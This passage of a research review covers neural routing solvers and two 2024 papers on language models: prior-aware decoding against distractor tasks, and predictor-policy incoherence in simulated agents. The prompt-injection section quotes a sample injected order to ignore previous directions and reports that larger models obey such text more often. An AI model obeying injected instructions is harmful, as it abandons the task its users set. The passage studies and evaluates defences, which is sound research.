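Classical programs also do better on realistic problems. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested networks on 228 benchmark problems, many from maps and chip designs. The networks had been trained on cities scattered evenly at random. LKH-3's tours averaged 0.03% longer than the best known, while those of the best network, DRHG, averaged 1.71% longer. On problems with fewer than 1,000 cities, DRHG took about 13 minutes per problem and LKH-3 took eight seconds. Some networks did worse than random insertion, a simple rule that adds cities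 in random order wherever they lengthen the tour least. Gaile and colleagues trained and tested their network on the same kind and size of random problem, so their results don't show how well it would do on other kinds or sizes.

Supervised and reinforcement learning remain the main ways to train these solvers, according to Ba and colleagues, but work on unsupervised training has continued. *Structure As Search* (2025) describes a network that produces a complete tour directly, without the local search that a 2023 unsupervised method needed.

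Sun, Zhang and Qian (2026), in *Connected by Construction*, removed the need for penalties against separate loops. Their method sets one city aside, joins all the others in a branching network without loops, and then links the remaining city to two of them. The result is always connected, and it is a tour if every city has exactly two links. The method assigns probabilities to these structures and adjusts them until each city has two links on average. Its loss can then be the expected length alone, whereas the 2022 loss combined length with three kinds of penalty.

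## Language models that follow the wrong task or misjudge their own actions

A language model usually gets its task in ordinary words, in a prompt that may also contain text suggesting a different task, whereas a loss function for SAT or the travelling salesman problem defines exactly what counts as a good answer. Draguns's two 2024 papers with Raymond Douglas deal with failures that can result, either because the model does the wrong task or because its predictions are a poor guide to action.

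### Distractor tasks

A distractor task is an unintended task that a language model infers from its prompt and follows instead of the intended one. For example, a prompt might ask for the alphabet in capital letters without D. If the answer so far is A, B, C, the next letter should be E. But the model may well write D, because D nearly always follows C in the many alphabets in its training text. The distractor task here is reciting the ordinary alphabet.

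In the first version of their paper, *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024) called this the problem of strong priors. They noted that even GPT-4 was prone to it. When they asked the model for the numbers up to 30 without multiples of 13, it left out 13 but not 26.

Some of these failures show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse. One example is prompt injection, in which the text a model is supposed to process contains an instruction and the model obeys it. In one of the paper's tests, a model must repeat its input word for word, and the input might be an order to ignore previous directions and output the first prime number. The smallest GPT-2 model had an 88.6% chance of answering correctly, compared with 49.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 32.7% for the 13-billion-parameter version.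 The larger models are probably better at following instructions, including those they should only copy.

To define the problem formally, Douglas and his co-authors split the prompt into a task description and data, which includes any part of the answer already written. They then compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the task description, measuring the difference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A difference near 0 means the description has almost no effect.

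The average difference was between 0.12 and 0.18 on three of the four sets of tasks, but 0.78 on prompt injection. Models still often failed on prompt injection, even though removing the task description changed their predictions a great deal. A large difference therefore doesn't show that a model is following the right task, though a small one suggests that it isn't.

### Prior-aware decoding

Prior-aware decoding (PAD) uses the same comparison to correct the model's output. It works on logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token, and combines two sets of them:

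L = L_O + α(L_O − L_W)

L_O holds the logits for the original prompt, and L_W holds those for a weakened prompt without the task description. Their difference is how much the description changes each token's score. The number α sets how much to amplify that change, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

The logits in this table are invented to show the arithmetic for the alphabet without D.

| | D | E |
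|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, L_O | 6 | 4 |
| Weakened prompt, L_W | 7 | 2 |
| Difference, L_O − L_W | −1 | 2 |
| Result with α = 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Result with α = 2 | 4 | 8 |

The original prompt gives D a higher score than E. If these were the only two possible tokens, the model would write D 88% of the time. But the task description lowers D's score and raises E's, so amplifying its effect favors E. The chance of E rises from 12% to 73% with α = 1 and 98% with α = 2.

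Douglas and colleagues gave an example from GPT-2 in which the letter to skip was H. The model scored H at −74.8 and I at −77.8 with the task description, and −68.1 and −73.8 without it. The description lowered both scores, but it lowered H's more. With α = 1, H would still lead by 0.3. With α = 2, the letter I would lead by 2.4. The researchers used α = 4, which put I ahead by 7.8.

The formula follows from an assumption about how the two tasks combine. Let p_C be the probabilities of a model that takes the whole prompt into account, and p_L those of a model that follows only the local pattern. The researchers assume that the real model's probabilities, p_M, are a weighted product of the two:

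p_M ∝ p_C^γ · p_L^(1−γ)

Here γ is the weight on the correct task, and ∝ means "proportional to". Solving for p_C gives

p_C ∝ p_M^(1+α) · p_L^(−α), with α = (1 − γ)/γ

Taking logarithms turns this into the PAD formula. If the correct task has a third of the weight, for example, the right α is 2. In practice nobody knows γ, and the weakened prompt only approximates p_L. Setting α too high also amplifies random errors in the logits.

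### Results on eleven models

The researchers tested PAD on 11 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 2, two models from the French company Mistral, and three later models from OpenAI. They used four sets of tasks. Two covered prompt injection and variations on common sequences such as the alphabet. In the third, models had to break a repeating pattern at its last symbol. The fourth redefined words, for instance by swapping "lawful" and "unlawful" and then asking whether fraud is lawful.

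With α = 2, PAD did better than the unmodified model in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was for the larger Llama 2 on breaking patterns, where the probability of a correct answer rose from 4.1% to 46.5%. In the other three combinations, PAD did worse by at most 4.1 points.

The average gain is less clear. Douglas and colleagues report 30 percentage points, which matches the row of means at the bottom of their results table. But the 11 rows above it give an average gain of 14.6 points. The table below compares the two.

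| Task set | Average of model rows, unmodified (%) | Average of model rows, α = 2 (%) | Gain from model rows (points) | Gain from printed means (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 69.0 | 79.7 | 10.7 | 26.5 |
| Breaking a pattern | 8.0 | 22.7 | 14.6 | 30.1 |
| Redefined words | 57.1 | 73.0 | 15.9 | 31.2 |
| Common sequences | 20.7 | 37.8 | 17.1 | 32.3 |
| All four | 38.7 | 53.3 | 14.6 | 30.0 |

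The smaller figure is more credible because anyone can recalculate it from the individual results. Those results also reproduce the count of 41 improvements and the reported median, a 40% relative increase in the share of tasks completed. PAD therefore helped consistently, but by about half the reported mean, and models still failed nearly half the time.

Weakening the prompt worked much better than weakening the model. The researchers tried keeping the full prompt and taking L_W from a smaller model of the same family, as in an earlier method called contrastive decoding. With α = 1, this helped in only 10 of 16 cases, and the median relative increase was 0.3%, compared with 27% for PAD.

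PAD also needs a prompt that divides cleanly into task and data. In the experiments, a short script could split every prompt in a set the same way, but in a long conversation instructions and data may be mixed together. To avoid the split, the researchers tried making the weakened version by adding an instruction to consider only the most recent part of the prompt. The average gain with this version was less than one point, but it helped in the three cases where ordinary PAD did not.

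All 11 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how much PAD would help current ones. PAD also requires access to the model's logits and runs the model twice for each token.

### Related methods and prompt injection

Image generators already used a formula similar to PAD's, called classifier-free guidance, to make pictures match their descriptions more closely. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024) applied a formula equivalent to PAD's to language models, but it removed a source document from the prompt. Amplifying the document's effect made summaries more faithful to it, especially where the document contradicted what a model had learned in training. The more distinctive contribution of Douglas and his co-authors was to apply the idea to task descriptions and connect it to inverse scaling.

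Later research also supports their diagnosis. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) attributes language models' failures at simple tasks, such as counting and forming acronyms, to the influence of token sequences the models have learned to expect.

The evidence that PAD defends against prompt injection is much weaker. The test used a fixed set of injected instructions, but a real attacker can keep rewriting them until one works. Douglas and colleagues themselves called for harder tests before drawing conclusions about security.

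Other researchers working on prompt injection in 2025 trained models to treat instructions inside data as mere text, or restricted what an agent can do after reading untrusted text, for example by preventing it from sending email. Such restrictions limit the damage even when the model follows the wrong task, while PAD only makes that mistake less likely.

### When a good predictor makes a bad agent

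Douglas, Draguns, Karwowski, Bae and Krakovna wrote a paper on failures that would remain even if a model's predictions were perfect, and presented it as a poster at a 2024 ICLR workshop on language models for agents. They studied simulated agents, which take whatever action a predictive model expects a successful actor to take. For example, a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess this way.

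Their first example is a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. A model learns from records of the trades and profits, but the records leave out the information the trader relied on.

The model predicts as well as it can. If rises and falls are equally common, it gives buying and selling a 50% chance each and correctly predicts a profit after either. But an agent that acts on these predictions is only guessing, so it loses money half the time. The model still predicts a profit after every trade because a purchase in its training data was always evidence that the price was about to rise, but the agent's own purchase isn't evidence of this.

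This error is called an auto-suggestive delusion, and researchers had described it before 2024. Douglas and colleagues suggest that it contributes to language models' false statements. For example, a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text the model continues from. Because people who write a name usually know it is correct, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

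### The three-card game

The paper's new idea is predictor-policy incoherence, in which the misleading evidence concerns the agent's own future choices. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Douglas and colleagues explain the problem with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so that is the best plan. Choosing a heart first gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses.

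Now suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win only if they play two more diamonds, which happens 25% of the time. After a first heart, they win 50% of the time. Winning games are therefore twice as likely to start with a heart as with a diamond. A simulated agent that copies the winners plays a diamond first with probability 1/3, which is worse than choosing at random.

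But if the agent did start with a diamond, it would go on to win, because every winner who started that way played two more diamonds and the agent would do the same. Its first choice is too cautious because it reflects how random players would continue rather than how the agent itself would. The same problem can make an agent less likely to choose any plan that needs several good moves in a row.

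Retraining the model on the agent's own games corrects this. In these games a first diamond always leads to a win, so diamonds make up a larger share of the winning first moves. The 1/3 figure comes from the paper, and the later figures come from applying its rule again.

| Policy | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Copying the winners | 1/3 | 2/3 |
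| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Each retraining doubles the odds of a first diamond, because a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart.

### The convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy under certain conditions. The game must have a finite number of states and actions, a fixed starting point and a limited number of turns, and the only reward must be a win or a loss at the end. The original policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state, because retraining can't recover an action that never occurs. Each round of retraining must exactly reproduce the action probabilities among winning games, which a real network with limited data can only approximate.

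The proof centres on the update for a single choice. Each round multiplies an action's probability by the chance that it leads to a win, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one final move wins 60% of the time and another 50%, the odds in favour of the better move grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, reaching about 38 times their starting value after 20 rounds. Once the last choices are close to optimal, the same reasoning applies to the choice before them, and so on back to the first move.

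A result close to this one was already known. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) studied a method that multiplies each action's probability by its expected reward. When the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected reward is the chance of winning, so the two updates are the same. The 2021 proof also covers continuous actions and other sizes of reward, and shows that the expected reward never falls from one round to the next. Douglas and colleagues do not cite it. Their main contribution is using this kind of update to explain how predictive models turn into better agents.

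### The padlock and tic-tac-toe experiments

Douglas and colleagues tested both problems on small transformers. For auto-suggestive delusion, they used a padlock with 15 two-way switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five changed at random. The training examples came from experts who knew the whole code and flipped only the switches that needed changing. The model could learn the ten fixed digits but had no way of knowing the other five.

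In the examples, the lock always opened once an expert finished flipping switches, so the model became far too confident that its own guesses had opened the lock. The researchers then had the model play, marked which attempts failed, and retrained it on the results.

Their delusion measure compares the model's predicted chance that the lock is open with the true chance, and is zero when they match. A model that is certain of something with a one-in-four chance of being true would score 1.386. Retraining lowered the score from 1.3863 to 0.1773, so the model's predictions became much more realistic, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The small gain isn't surprising, because the last five digits can only be found by trial and error. Learning from experts was still valuable, as a model trained only on random moves opened 0.05% of the locks.

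To study predictor-policy incoherence, the researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on victory, so that it predicted moves from games its side goes on to win, and had it play a random opponent. They then retrained it twice on its own games, in which it always moved first. The table shows its average score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw) and its incoherence, measured as the gap between its move probabilities with and without conditioning on victory.

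| Victory-conditioned model | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one retraining | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better, and most of the improvement came from the first retraining. Its incoherence did not clearly fall, and ended slightly higher than it began when the model moved first. Douglas and colleagues explain that their theory predicts better play but guarantees less incoherence only in the limit of many rounds.

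That explanation is consistent with the mathematics. Even in the three-card game, the incoherence of the first choice rises slightly after one retraining, from 0.057 to 0.059, before falling. But two rounds of tic-tac-toe provide no evidence that incoherence eventually disappears in a real network. They also don't show that the model improved because it became less incoherent, since practice against the same random opponent could help in other ways.

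### Later work on simulated agents

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) later clarified when retraining of this kind works. Their paper, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a family of methods that train a model to predict which action leads to a requested result. After each round, these methods also learn from attempts that missed their target, by treating the result they achieved as the goal. The methods reach optimal behaviour when each action has a fixed outcome, and nearly optimal behaviour when chance plays a very small part. With more randomness, they can become unstable.

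Asking an agent for the best possible result can favour a risky action that usually fails but occasionally earns a very high reward. Such an action will be common among the top results even when a safer one earns more on average. The 2024 theorem avoids this problem because it covers only agents that either win or lose and learn only from wins. Štrupl and his co-authors identify this as a special case in which learning always converges, though more slowly because the agent discards so many attempts. The theorem therefore doesn't extend automatically to agents that pursue scores, profits or other graded rewards.

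Douglas and colleagues had also hoped to extend their results to full-scale language models. They argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might make models more capable partly by reducing delusion and incoherence. Consistent with this idea, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models were worse at predicting text written by people after RLHF but better at predicting their own. When continuing its own text, an RLHF model gave its top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models.

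Li and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to predict its own future actions to carry out a long plan. Similarly, in the three-card game, a first diamond is a good choice only for a player who will follow it with two more. However, Li and colleagues measured how predictable the text was, not incoherence as the 2024 paper defines it. RLHF models also reuse long phrases across answers, which makes their text easier to predict. The difference in confidence remained after the researchers adjusted for variety of wording, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

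*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines a related limit on what observation can reveal. It describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose observed behaviour fits two different models of the disease. If another drug raises every patient's blood pressure, the first treatment has a 20% chance of success and the second 80% under one model, but 80% and 40% under the other. Observers can't tell which treatment the AI would then choose, and more data from the original patients wouldn't help.
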